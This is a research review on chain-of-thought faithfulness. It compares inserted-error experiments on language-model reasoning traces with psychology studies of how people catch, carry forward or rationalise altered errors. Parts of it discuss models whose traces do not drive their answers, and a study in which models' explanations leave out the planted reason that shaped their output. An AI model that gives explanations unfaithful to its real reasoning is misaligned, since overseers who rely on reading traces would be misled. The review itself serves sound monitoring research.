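# What carried-forward and corrected errors reveal about reasoning in people and language models

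## Reasoning traces, causal use and the inserted-error test

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before it gives an answer. Models tend to do better on multi-step problems when they write one, and many researchers hope to monitor models by reading these traces. But the written steps may not produce the answer. A model could compute the answer inside the network and write steps that have no effect on it.

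One way to test whether a model uses its written reasoning to reach its answer is to insert an error. An experimenter changes a correct step into a wrong one, lets the model continue, and checks whether the final answer changes. The answer may follow the error, the model may state a correction, or it may reach the right answer while leaving the error uncorrected. Researchers disagree about what each of these patterns implies. Psychologists have studied similar behavior in people for much longer, both when people make their own mistakes and when someone secretly alters what they produced.

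### How a model writes a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far, passes it through the network once, and outputs one more token. The software appends that token to the text and the cycle starts again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's question, Sₖ is the text after k cycles, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". The trace and the answer come out of the same loop. The trace is simply the part that comes first.

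The network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute in a single cycle. Written intermediate results let later cycles build on earlier ones. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can read the board and add one word before forgetting again. Anything that person wants to keep has to go on the board. People rely less on scratch paper because they also remember what they were doing.

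A shopkeeper has 4 boxes of 6 pens. She gives 5 pens away and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. How much money does she take in? Given this problem, a model would typically write 4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 5 = 19 and 19 × 2 = 38, and then answer 38 dollars.

### Editing the text

To run the test on this trace, the experimenter changes the first result to 26, deletes everything after it, and gives the text back to the model as the beginning of its own reply. The model then continues from "4 × 6 = 26". If "24 − 5 = 19" were left in, the model could copy the right number from it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) formalize the procedure in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They replace step sₜ with a corrupted version and let a model regenerate all the later steps. They define the step's probability of necessity as the probability that the answer is now wrong, given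 that it was right with the original trace.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the inserted-error test on a 175-billion-parameter assistant, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A second model wrote a mistaken version of one sentence, the assistant wrote the rest of the trace, and the researchers then prompted it for the single most likely option. In one item, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The second model changed 24% to 20%. The assistant worked out 6% instead of 7.2%, found no 6% among the options and chose 4.67%, a figure that neither calculation gives. The edit clearly had an effect, but the final choice reflects it only imprecisely.

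Results from open-ended arithmetic are easier to interpret. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on word problems much like the one about pens. They usually raised or lowered a number by 1, 2 or 3, cut the text there and let the model finish. They also checked by hand that the altered number mattered to the answer, because otherwise a right answer might only mean that the edit was harmless.

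*Breaking the Chain* (2026) points out that when each step determines the next, as in tracing the execution of a Python program, an edit has exactly one correct consequence. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses this idea for scoring. A program replays the arithmetic after the changed value, and the model's answer counts as following the edit only if it matches the replayed result. With 26 pens, the replay gives 21 and then 42. The protocol also includes a control edit that keeps the meaning the same, such as rewording "4 boxes of 6" as "6 pens in each of 4 boxes". The answer should then stay at 38. If rewording alone changed the answer, a changed answer after the edit to 26 would be weak evidence that the number was responsible.

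### What remains of the original value

As the network processes text, it computes a large set of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations last for one cycle, and the next cycle recomputes them from the text. In practice the software caches some of them to save time, but as Levy and colleagues point out, everything in the cache could be recomputed from the tokens. Once the experimenter changes 24 to 26, the network computes its activations from the edited text, so the model has no record of the original 24 to compare with 26. If it still arrives at 38, it must have worked out the right value again from the question or from the rest of the trace, where "4 × 6" still appears.

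This rebuilding can begin before the model reaches the error. Activations at positions before the edit depend only on the text before the edit, so the edit doesn't change them. At the equals sign in "4 × 6 =", the network presumably still predicts 24 as the next token, and later positions can use that prediction.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that models draw on such predictions. The experimenters forced Claude models to reply to a sentence with a random word, then asked whether the word was intended or an accident. The models usually answered that it was an accident. When the experimenters inserted a representation of the word into the activations before the forced reply, Claude Opus 4.1 more often answered that the word was intended. Inserting it after the reply had no similar effect. The experiment shows that models can use such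 predictions, but it tested single words rather than sums, so how much they matter in arithmetic remains unknown.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models internally represent how unlikely the latest token was under their own previous prediction, and that this representation affects how uncertain their next prediction is. A model can therefore register a 26 as unexpected without having stored a 24 to compare it with. This is one reason to ask whether models treat inserted errors like their own.

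### Two paths from question to answer

The question can influence the answer through the trace or directly, because it stays in the model's context while the model writes its reply. A capable model can work out the price of 19 pens with little help from a three-line trace. The inserted-error test holds the question fixed and changes only the trace, so if the answer shifts reliably with the edit, the trace influenced it. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because several different processes would leave 38 in place and counting outcomes cannot distinguish them.

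In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) estimated the strength of both paths with causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. Let Y₀₀ be the answer to the original question with its original trace. The indirect effect, E[Y₀₀ − Y₀₁], is the average difference in the answer when the question stays the same but the trace comes from a different question. The direct effect, E[Y₀₀ − Y₁₀], is the average difference when the question changes but the trace stays the same. In the pens example, the test for the indirect effect would ask about 4 boxes but supply a trace that works out 5 boxes (30, 25, 50). The test for the direct effect would ask about 5 boxes but supply the trace for 4.

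On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the indirect effect for ChatGPT was 56.3 percentage points of accuracy and the direct effect was 1.0. For GPT-4 the figures were 21.0 and 30.0. Both models are now old, but they show that two models can rely on the trace to very different degrees on the same problems. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether traces are used without specifying the model and the task.

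The model can also use the direct path from question to answer while it continues an edited trace. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) make the model continue immediately from the corrupted step. They prefer this to asking for the answer in a new turn, which would give the model a chance to solve the problem afresh. But the model can still use the question when generating every later token, so forced continuation probably reduces re-derivation without ruling it out.

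### Causal use and faithfulness

A trace has causal use if changing its content can change the answer. It is faithful, in the definition that Lanham and colleagues adopt, if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The inserted-error test gives direct evidence about causal use but only indirect evidence about faithfulness.

Levy and colleagues show that text can be in causal use and still mislead a reader. Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), each from the ones before it. Suppose the program adds 10 to every number when it writes and subtracts 10 when it reads. It would print 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Changing one printed number would change the later ones, so the text is in causal use, but a reader who took the numbers at face value would misunderstand the computation.

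In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) added to models' reasoning traces a reason for leaving an expected item out of a list, such as a line about avoiding Einstein out of hatred for humans. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the expected item appeared in 99.6% of ordinary responses and in 7.8% of responses after the planted line. When asked why the item was missing, the model cited the planted reason 1.0% of the time. The much larger Qwen3-235B gave the reason in 70.9% of cases when that reason sounded sensible. The trace contained the operative reason, so only the later explanation was untruthful. The experiment shows that a model's account of its answer can omit text that shaped the answer, but not that ordinary traces mislead.

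A reasoning trace can also accurately describe how a model reached its answer without having affected that answer. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the conclusion is fixed can still be faithful. For example, a model might compute 38 in a single pass by multiplying, subtracting and doubling, and then write out the same steps.

Both properties differ from validity, which means that the steps form a correct derivation. A model could internally price all 24 pens at 48 dollars, subtract 10 dollars for the ones given away, and still write the usual 24, 19, 38. That trace would be valid but not faithful. A model can also reach a right answer without a valid trace. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems still solved 82% of problems of the kind they had trained on, without ever writing a valid trace.

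Researchers use "faithful" for several of these things. Paul and colleagues use it for how reliably a model uses its reasoning steps, while Yee and colleagues call a recovery faithful when the model identifies the error in its text. As a result, studies that appear to disagree sometimes differ only in what they mean by the word.

### Four outcomes

After the inserted "4 × 6 = 26", the model's continuation can go four ways.

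| Outcome | Example of the continuation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | 26 − 5 = 21, and 21 × 2 = 42 | 42 |
| Open recovery | Wait, 4 × 6 is 24. So 24 − 5 = 19, and 19 × 2 = 38 | 38 |
| Silent recovery | After giving 5 away she has 19 left, and 19 × 2 = 38 | 38 |
| Disruption | 26 × 2 = 52 | 52, or anything else except 38 and 42 |

Propagation in this strict sense requires the predicted wrong answer. Jia and Mu use a looser category that includes wrong answers generally, and they acknowledge that in borderline cases the inserted step may not have caused the wrong answer. They checked whether wording found only in the inserted error reappeared in the continuation. It did so more often when the answer was wrong than when the model ignored the edit. The strict rule misses some cases in which the model used the trace. In the table's last row, for example, the model plainly used the 26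 but then omitted the subtraction, so its answer counts as disrupted. Other disrupted answers may arise because the edit affected the model in some way unrelated to the number.

A recovery counts as open only if the text identifies the error. If the model writes "24 − 5 = 19" with no comment on the 26, the recovery is silent under Yee and colleagues' rule. They annotated their transcripts by hand after failing to build an accurate automatic annotator, and Jia and Mu's results suggest that this was prudent. Jia and Mu had a language model re-label 15,336 continuations without propagated errors under four differently worded instructions. The share classed as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators who applied the same definitions to a sample of 500 agreed on 97.4% of cases. People can apply the distinction well enough, but an automated count of silent recoveries may depend more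 on the wording of the instructions than on the model being studied.

Jia and Mu call the silent outcome "silent bypass", which implies that the model ignored the trace. "Silent recovery" is safer because it describes only what a reader can see.

### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists divide human errors according to where they arise. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defines a slip as an action the person did not intend, and he excludes errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems. James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, calls an error a mistake when the actions go as intended but the plan is inadequate. For example, a physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip, while one who adjusts an antibiotic dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake.

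By this standard, "4 × 6 = 26" imitates a slip, because multiplying boxes by pens was the right plan and only the product is wrong. Most numerical edits also imitate slips, including those that miscopy a figure from the question. Writing "4 + 6 = 10" would usually be a mistake, because adding is the wrong plan. Jia and Mu include some edits that imitate mistakes, such as swapped operators in arithmetic and reversed conclusions in other subjects, though a swapped operator could also be a slip in writing the symbol.

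An inserted slip resembles a human slip only in form. Norman argues that because people catch some slips as they make them, they must have a monitoring mechanism separate from the one that selects and executes the act. Someone who writes 26 while meaning 24 can check the result against that intention. The model has only the text and what it computes from it. That may be enough to repair an inserted slip such as "4 × 6 = 26", since the arithmetic is wrong whatever the question was. But an inserted "4 + 6 = 10" is correct arithmetic, so the model can find the error only by going back to the question about boxes and pens.

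## How people catch or carry forward their own errors

People also catch slips more often than errors in the plan. In *Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving*, Allwood (1984) had students talk through problems as they solved them, and classified the 327 errors they made. Panko (2008) reports the counts in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*. About six in ten of the errors were execution errors, such as a wrong multiplication, and the students caught 83% of these without prompting. They caught 48% of their errors in choosing a solution method and 25% of their errors in higher-level mathematics. The students never noticed when they had skipped a step. Skipped steps made up only 9% of all errors but 29% of the errors left at the end, the same share as execution errors.

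A student who multiplies wrongly can compare the product with what she meant to work out, as Norman's account of slips predicts, but a skipped step leaves nothing on the page to compare. High detection rates show that students checked their calculations. They don't show that later steps used the results, since a student can check a number she never needs. To find out whether the answer depended on a step, a researcher has to see whether an error in that step carries through to the later work.

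### What prompts people to notice

Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, studied what makes solvers suspect an error. Ten people thought aloud while solving two statistics problems, and ten received instructions after each sub-step to check it in various ways. The solvers detected 25 of 56 errors, and about half of those 25 were computational. Most often, they noticed an error because a calculation gave an extreme value. Sometimes they disliked another aspect of the solution, and sometimes they noticed the error for no apparent reason. They found errors by repeating a calculation only when they had been told to check.

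The most common check was whether the result looked plausible. If the shopkeeper's 19 pens came out at 380 dollars, most people would stop, because they have a rough idea of what pens should cost. That idea comes from the question and general knowledge, so a solver can apply it without rereading any steps. A smaller error passes this check, since 42 dollars looks as reasonable as 38. A person who carries a wrong 26 forward may therefore have read it carefully and found nothing odd.

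Prompting people to check their work helps, though less than one might expect. The checking instructions led the solvers to remove nine errors, but Allwood and Montgomery found that people tended to respond to the instructions routinely or without much elaboration. Still, this suggests that people can correct some errors they would otherwise have left alone. Someone may leave an error in place because nothing prompted a check, even if they relied heavily on the wrong step.

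Detection also doesn't guarantee correction. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) reviews the ways of noticing errors that Allwood's work distinguished. A solver may find an error while looking over her work with no particular suspicion, react to a strange result with an immediate guess about what went wrong, or feel that something is off without being able to say what. Other researchers discussed in the review separate detecting an error from identifying it and from recovering. A person can therefore detect an error, say "that can't be right", and still carry it forward into a wrong answer.

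The review also describes work by Woods (1984), who found that operators easily caught their own execution errors but needed an outsider to identify errors of diagnosis. People who have misdiagnosed a problem tend to interpret new information in light of that diagnosis, so later results that fit it seem to confirm it. In this case, an uncorrected error is good evidence that the person is using the wrong diagnosis to interpret what follows, whether or not she has put it into words.

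### Spoken steps and remembered values

Much of this evidence comes from people talking while they work, so it matters how what they say relates to what they think. Ericsson and Simon argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people who think aloud report what they are attending to in short-term memory. They hold that talking changes people's thinking only if the instructions make them report something they would not otherwise have attended to.

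If that is right, a solver who says "twenty-four pens" already has the 24 in mind and would have subtracted 5 from it even if she had said nothing. Suppose instead that she miscalculates, says "twenty-six", and answers 42 dollars. Her answer clearly depended on 26, but probably on the 26 in her memory, which she was only reporting when she spoke. Now suppose she calculates 24 but says "twenty-six" by a slip of the tongue. She would probably answer 38, and a listener would record a silent recovery even though she never had the wrong value in mind.

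An error carried forward shows that the answer depended on the wrong value, but not where the person stored that value. Writing it down makes the source harder to identify, because the person can then either reread the value or remember it, and both usually lead to the same answer. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change what is on the paper without changing what the person remembers. Psychologists have done this by secretly altering what people produced.

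### Holding partial results in mind

In mental arithmetic, people work without written steps. Hitch (1978), in *The Role of Short-Term Working Memory in Mental Arithmetic*, read people sums such as 325 + 46 and had them write down only the total. When people had to write the hundreds first, they had to hold the units and tens in memory for longer, and they got more of those digits wrong. Since the sums were the same, the extra errors show that the total depended on partial results that people could forget. People also did better when they had an external record of the problem, which left them less to remember.

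*Separate roles for executive and phonological components of working memory* (Furst and Hitch, 2000) tested whether people hold the numbers in inner speech. Thirty students added pairs of three-digit numbers. Eighteen saw each problem for four seconds, while the other 12 could see it until they finished. In one condition, the students also had to repeat the word "the" once a second, which occupies the inner speech that people use to rehearse numbers.

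| | Wrong answers, arithmetic alone | Wrong answers while repeating "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Problem visible for four seconds | 16.0% | 32.4% |
| Problem visible throughout | 10.2% | 9.3% |

A second distracting task, reciting the alphabet from a random letter, had much the same effect. With the two tasks pooled, the rise in errors on the briefly shown problems was statistically reliable. The direct test of whether distraction affected the two groups differently did not reach statistical significance, so the contrast between the rows is less certain than it appears from the percentages.

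Still, the most likely explanation is that students relied on inner speech when they had nowhere else to find the numbers, and could read them off the screen otherwise. So if disrupting a student's inner speech doesn't change her answer while the problem is on the screen, she may not have been using inner speech, or she may have been using it and looked back at the screen when it failed.

The students' errors also reveal a value that they never wrote down. In 245 + 162, the tens add up to 10, so a student should write 0 and carry 1 to the hundreds. One who forgets the carry writes 307 instead of 407. The answer is wrong by exactly 100, the value of the missing carry, which is unusually specific evidence that the answer depends on a step done only in the student's head. Forgotten carries accounted for 23.2% of the errors on briefly shown problems, more than any other kind that Furst and Hitch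 identified.

### Partial results that outlast their use

A partial result can also stay in mind after it is no longer needed. In *Activation of the intermediate sum in intentional and automatic calculations*, Abramovich and Goldfarb (2015) showed people three digits one after another, such as 4, 2 and 9. They then asked whether a given number was the sum and whether a given digit had appeared in the problem. In the key trials, that digit was the intermediate sum, here 6 (4 + 2), which had not appeared. People wrongly said they had seen it 18.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a neighboring digit such as 7. Even when they answered correctly, they took longer to reject the intermediate sum (1,348 milliseconds) than the neighbor (1,125 milliseconds).

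The 18 people in the analysis had evidently worked out the 6, and some later mistook it for part of the question. Since the digits arrived one at a time, most people presumably added 9 to the 6 to get 15. But the experiment measured only whether the 6 was still active, and a number can be active without being used to reach the answer.

A second experiment by Abramovich and Goldfarb found the same kind of activation when people didn't have to add. They flashed a problem such as 8 + 3 + 4 for 150 milliseconds and told people to ignore it and say only whether the next number was odd or even. People responded in 576 milliseconds when that number was the sum of the first two digits, here 11, and in 590 when it was unrelated. The effect is small, but it suggests that the mind can produce a partial result it doesn't use in the task. Showing that someone's answer changes when an intermediate value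 changes is therefore stronger evidence that they use the value than showing that they computed it.

People may also begin a later step before finishing the earlier one. Sackur and Dehaene (2009), in *The Cognitive Architecture for Chaining of Two Mental Operations*, had people add 2 to a digit or subtract 2 from it, and then say whether the result was larger or smaller than 5. Someone who sees 4 and has to add 2 should compare 6 with 5. Sackur and Dehaene found that the comparison started early and at first used the 4 on the screen. The final responses were usually right, so people did go on to use the intermediate result. Even in a two-step task, people can draw on both the question and the partial result, and a correct response isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

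### A sum that most people get wrong

Some errors reveal a partial result even though everything up to that point was correct. Giannouli (2013), in *Number perseveration in healthy subjects*, showed 300 university students eight numbers, one at a time, and asked them to add as they went along:

1,000 + 40 + 1,000 + 30 + 1,000 + 20 + 1,000 + 10

The answer is 4,100. Only 70 students gave it, while 184 (61.3%) wrote 5,000 and the remaining 46 wrote something else.

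The running totals are 1,000, 1,040, 2,040, 2,070, 3,070, 3,090 and 4,090. Adding the final 10 makes 4,100, but most students seem to have carried the 1 into the thousands column instead of the hundreds. Giannouli attributes this to repetition. The thousands digit has changed repeatedly, and people continue the pattern at the last step, where it no longer applies.

The wrong answer 5,000 is probably not an error carried forward. A student who misadded early on and reached 2,080 instead of 2,070 would have finished at 4,110 if every later step was right. The answer 5,000 makes most sense if the student correctly reached 4,090 and slipped on the last step. This suggests that the answer depended on the running total, because a student who first added all the thousands and then all the tens would have had 4,000 and 100, and would have been much less tempted to answer 5,000. The students wrote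 down only the final sum and nobody observed their running totals, so this is inferred from the pattern of answers.

Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the error. Giannouli tested the students' memory for digits and for sequences of taps on blocks, and neither predicted who would answer 5,000. Neither showing the numbers more slowly nor printing each 1,000 in red made a reliable difference. In the group that had 15 seconds per number, 51.7% still gave the wrong round number, compared with 70% in the group that had one second. Students had ample time to check, but 5,000 is a plausible total for a sum with so many thousands in it, so a check for extreme values would not have caught it.

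### Slowing down after an error

People also show signs, apart from what they say, that they have noticed an error. Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994), which draws on a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes, describes how people notice some errors from the outcome and others from the action itself. Typists, for example, can know that they have hit the wrong key without looking at the screen.

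The classic laboratory evidence comes from Rabbitt's *Errors and Error Correction in Choice-Response Tasks* (1966), in which people pressed one of several keys as quickly as possible in response to a series of signals. They could correct their errors without any feedback, and the corrections came faster than ordinary correct responses, so the right response was probably already under way when they made the wrong one. People also took longer to respond to the next signal after an error, an effect psychologists call post-error slowing.

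The obvious explanation for why people slow down after an error is that they become more careful. Dutilh, Vandekerckhove and colleagues (2012), in *Testing Theories of Post-error Slowing*, tested this explanation on a large set of decisions about whether strings of letters were words. They used a model in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold and then responds. The threshold rose after errors, and this accounted for almost all of the slowing.

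Notebaert, Houtman and colleagues (2009) argue in *Post-error Slowing* that people instead slow down after errors because errors are usually rare, and rare events are distracting. When the researchers made the task so hard that errors outnumbered correct responses, people slowed down after correct responses instead. Rare, irrelevant sounds also slowed people down. In *Neural Mechanisms of Post-error Adjustments of Decision Policy in Parietal Cortex*, Purcell and Kiani (2016) found some support for both explanations in humans and monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. After errors, the subjects needed more evidence to decide, but the quality of the incoming evidence fell, so their decisions became slower without becoming more accurate.

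The dispute affects what we can infer from a pause. If slowing reflects caution, a solver who pauses after writing 26 has probably registered that something is wrong, but if it reflects surprise, the pause may show only that something unusual happened. Either way, the pause doesn't show whether she went on to use the 26.

### The brain's response to errors

Brain activity gives an earlier sign of error detection than the next response does. In *A Neural System for Error Detection and Compensation*, Gehring, Goss and colleagues (1993) showed people rows of letters such as SSHSS and had them squeeze with the left or right hand depending on the middle letter. When people squeezed with the wrong hand, scalp electrodes picked up a negative voltage that peaked about a tenth of a second after that hand's muscles became active. Psychologists call this signal the error-related negativity. It was larger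 when the instructions stressed accuracy over speed. When it was larger, people also tended to squeeze less hard with the wrong hand, correct themselves more often and respond more slowly on the next trial.

The signal may arise because the brain compares the response it made with the one it should have made. It may instead reflect competition between the two responses while both are active, which would not require the brain to recognize an error. Either way, something related to the error happens in the brain before the person could report it. These tasks involve one quick response, with no partial result for a later step to use, so the signal is evidence about monitoring but not about whether an answer depended on an earlier step.

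People correct some errors before an observer could see them. In reaction-time tasks, the muscle for the wrong response sometimes contracts weakly just before the person makes the right one. Blavier and colleagues report that people made about ten times as many of these "error sketches" as visible errors. A record of finished responses would miss most of the errors people began to make.

People can also fail to report an error that they have visibly corrected. Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001), in *Error-related Brain Potentials Are Differentially Related to Awareness of Response Errors*, asked people to look away from a target that suddenly appeared. Their eyes often jumped toward it first, frequently without their noticing. They almost always corrected these unnoticed errors immediately, and the error-related negativity, a brain response to errors, appeared whether or not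 they had noticed. They did not slow down on the trial after an unnoticed error.

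## What people do when their own output is secretly altered

Secretly altering a person's output is the closest human counterpart to editing a model's trace, except that the person may still remember the original.

### What the screen shows and what the fingers did

In *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists*, Logan and Crump (2010) had typists copy single words while a computer altered what appeared on the screen. The computer inserted errors in 6% of the words and corrected about 45% of the errors the typists made. A typist could therefore see an error she hadn't made, or see a word spelled correctly when she had mistyped it.

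The typists mostly relied on the screen when the researchers asked about their errors. They accepted blame for errors the computer had inserted and took credit for words it had corrected. But their fingers slowed only after errors they had made themselves, including those the computer had corrected.

Logan and Crump infer that typing involves two nested monitoring loops. The outer loop selects the word to type and uses the screen to check whether it came out right. The inner loop turns that word into keystrokes and checks them by feel. The outer loop has little access to individual keystrokes, so a typist asked whether she made an error normally relies on the screen.

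In the third experiment, the researchers warned the typists that the computer would insert some errors and correct others, and asked them to say when it had done so. The typists now recognized inserted errors fairly well, but they still tended to take credit for the computer's corrections. Their fingers again slowed only after real errors. The warned typists must have had some information about their own keystrokes that they could report once they had a reason to look for it. An inserted error gives them that reason because it looks wrong and a warned typist will wonder who made it, but a corrected word looks fine and so gives them no reason to check.

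The typists therefore judged their own work by the altered text, but the alterations did not affect how they controlled their fingers. Each word was a separate task, however, so there was no later step for an inserted error to affect. To show that people build on an altered record, an experiment needs a task in which they must use the record to produce an answer.

### Words slipped into a saved list

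In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) had students listen to lists of about 20 words and type each word into a computer file. The screen then went dark for 30 seconds while the students counted backward by sevens. When it came back on, they could consult the file as they wrote down the words they had heard. Nobody altered the file for the first three lists. On the fourth, a researcher added an unrelated word while the student was counting.

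In the first experiment, all 72 students wrote down the added word. The researchers had prepared a similar extra word for each of the earlier lists but left it out of the file, and no student wrote down any of those words. The added word can only have come from the file, so this is unusually clear evidence that people's answers depended on an external record.

Some students may have copied the added word without believing they had heard it. They also rated how confident they were that they had heard each word, and 17 of the 36 students who found the added word at the top of the list gave it 0%, as did two of the 36 who found it in the middle. Average confidence was 46% for an added word at the top, 79% for one in the middle, and 89% for genuine words. Some students may have thought their job was to copy out whatever the file contained.

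Most students did not notice the change. When the researchers asked whether anything had stood out in the final list, 36% of the students with the added word at the top clearly described the insertion, as did 8% of those with it in the middle. The researchers then said that they might have added a word and asked the students to pick it out. This time, 53% of the first group and 28% of the second chose correctly, compared with about 5% expected from guessing.

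The students may have just been copying, so Risko and colleagues changed the test in their third experiment, showing 120 students the words one at a time and asking whether each had been on the original list. With the file in front of them, the students accepted the added word 78% of the time and genuine words 98% of the time. In a later test without the file, they accepted only 4% of entirely new words, which suggests that they had accepted the added word mainly because it was in their own file.

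Some students seem to have registered the added word as odd but accepted it anyway. Students took 1,559 milliseconds to accept a word added to the middle of the list, compared with 1,092 for a genuine word in the same position. The comparison was exploratory, and the difference was less clear for words at the top.

The altered file also changed what people remembered. In the second experiment, 40 students took a surprise memory test without the file. They said the added word had been on the list in 60% of cases, about as often as for genuine words (66%). In the third experiment, the figure was between 45% and 50%, against 70% for genuine words. Taking the file away would no longer remove the error, because many people now had it in memory too.

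### When people have reason to doubt the record

*On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation* (Pereira, Kelly and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, tested whether people rely less on a file they know to be unreliable. In the first experiment, 32 students judged words one at a time. After the fourth list, the researchers revealed the word they had added and asked the students whether they had noticed it. Only 19% said they had. The researchers then added a word to the fifth list as well. The second experiment was similar, but people had to type out only the words they believed they had seen, which makes mindless copying less likely.

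In the third experiment, the researchers told half of the people, before the fourth list, that they would not have the file when recalling the words. Those people got the file anyway, with a word added.

| | Accepted the added word | Accepted the genuine word before it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging words, before learning of a change | 94% | 100% |
| Judging words, after learning of a change | 72% | 100% |
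| Recalling words, before learning of a change | 78% | 93% |
| Recalling words, after learning of a change | 41% | 90% |
| Recalling words, expecting to have the file | 66% | 94% |
| Recalling words, not expecting to have the file | 44% | 91% |

A comparison group in the second experiment never learned of the first change, and its acceptance of the added word fell only from 65% to 58%. Most of the drop from 78% to 41% therefore seems to come from knowing that the file could be wrong. People who knew this became better at telling added words from genuine ones rather than suspicious of the whole file, since they accepted genuine words almost as often as before.

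When asked, 75% of the people who had expected to do without the file could pick out the added word, compared with 54% of those who had expected to have it. The first group probably put more effort into memorizing the words, which would have given them something to compare the file with. Pereira and colleagues also suggest that getting the file unexpectedly may have made them suspicious.

The same alteration can therefore have a large or small effect, depending on what else a person knows and how much she trusts the record. When a person leaves out the added word, it is hard to tell why. She may have read it and rejected it, or she may have recalled the list from memory and barely looked at the file. People who said they had relied more on the file typed the added word more often, which suggests that both things happen. But they reported this after the recall test, and some may have inferred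 their strategy from how the test went.

### Reasons for a choice they had not made

In these experiments, people treated an altered record as a true account of what they had heard or typed. People will also give reasons for a choice they did not make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed immediately in only 46 of 354 swapped trials (13%). Including every later sign of detection raised the figure to at most 26%. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

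People missed the swap about as often when the two faces looked very different as when they looked alike. Raters who didn't know which trials had a swap found the reasons given for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those given for faces people had actually chosen.

Some of these reasons can't explain the original choice. A man who had picked a blond woman but was handed the photograph of a dark-haired one might say that he chose her for her dark hair. He must have found that reason by looking at the photograph in his hand. Other people gave reasons that fit only the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding was solemn. They were evidently still drawing on memory, even though they had accepted the wrong photograph. Many reasons were too general to be tied to either face.

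The experiment shows that a person can sincerely give a reason that played no part in her decision. Explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs sounded so similar that Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that ordinary explanations are made up in the same way. The similarity alone doesn't establish this. A person who still has the photograph she chose can look at it and correctly identify her reasons, because the features that attracted her are still there. The swap shows that people can build an explanation from the record in front of them, but not how often they need to.

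People can also accept an altered choice without forgetting the original. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate 20 faces on a 10-point scale. The researchers later showed participants three of their ratings, each moved by three points, and asked for the reasons behind them. Participants missed the change about 41% of the time. But when the researchers revealed that some ratings were false and asked for the originals, participants gave the altered value in only 3% of trials. Most people who had accepted a false rating evidently still had better information in memory and, like the warned typists, used it when given a reason to.

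By contrast, many of Risko and colleagues' students later remembered the added words as genuine. One possible reason is that Sagana and colleagues told people about the changes before asking what they remembered, while Risko and colleagues kept the insertion secret until after the memory test.

### Arguments passed off as someone else's

A photograph or a rating records a decision but not the reasoning behind it. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, used written arguments, which are closer to a model's reasoning trace. They kept the wording of the arguments but changed who appeared to have written them.

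In the first experiment, 237 people solved five logic problems online, choosing from five possible answers and explaining each choice. They then saw each problem again, with another participant's answer and explanation and a reminder of their own answer, and could change their answer. On the fourth problem, the researchers presented each person's own answer and explanation as the other participant's, and the reminder showed an answer the person had not given. This was the valid answer if the person had been wrong, and the most common wrong answer if the person had been right.

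Afterward, 53% of the people said they had noticed the change, and the researchers excluded their results. Of those who had not noticed, 56% rejected their own argument and kept the answer the researchers had attributed to them. They were more likely to reject an argument for a wrong answer (66%) than one for the valid answer (41%). The share of people with the valid answer rose from 41% to 62%.

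Part of that rise is built into the design, because anyone who had been wrong could become right just by sticking with the attributed answer. If everyone had done so without reading a word, all the wrong answers would have become right and all the right ones wrong, raising accuracy from 41% to 59%. If people had instead rejected 56% of the arguments regardless of quality, accuracy would have reached about 51%, so roughly half of the rise requires no good judgment. The difference between the 66% and 41% rejection rates is better evidence that people could tell their good arguments from their bad ones.

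The experiment also leaves unclear how much the argument itself influenced people. Those who accepted it went back to their first answer, perhaps because the text persuaded them or because they solved the problem again and reached the same answer. The experiment didn't include a group that saw the attributed answer without any argument, which would have helped separate these explanations.

The second experiment gives more direct evidence on whether stated reasons produce answers. Trouche and colleagues first asked 174 people for a quick, intuitive answer to each problem, then asked for an argument and let them change the answer as they wrote. Twenty-three people (about 14%) changed their first answer and 141 kept it. People were about as likely to abandon a valid answer (13%) as an invalid one (17%), a difference that was not statistically reliable. On the problem that the researchers later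 switched, 63% of first answers were valid, compared with 57% after people had written their arguments.

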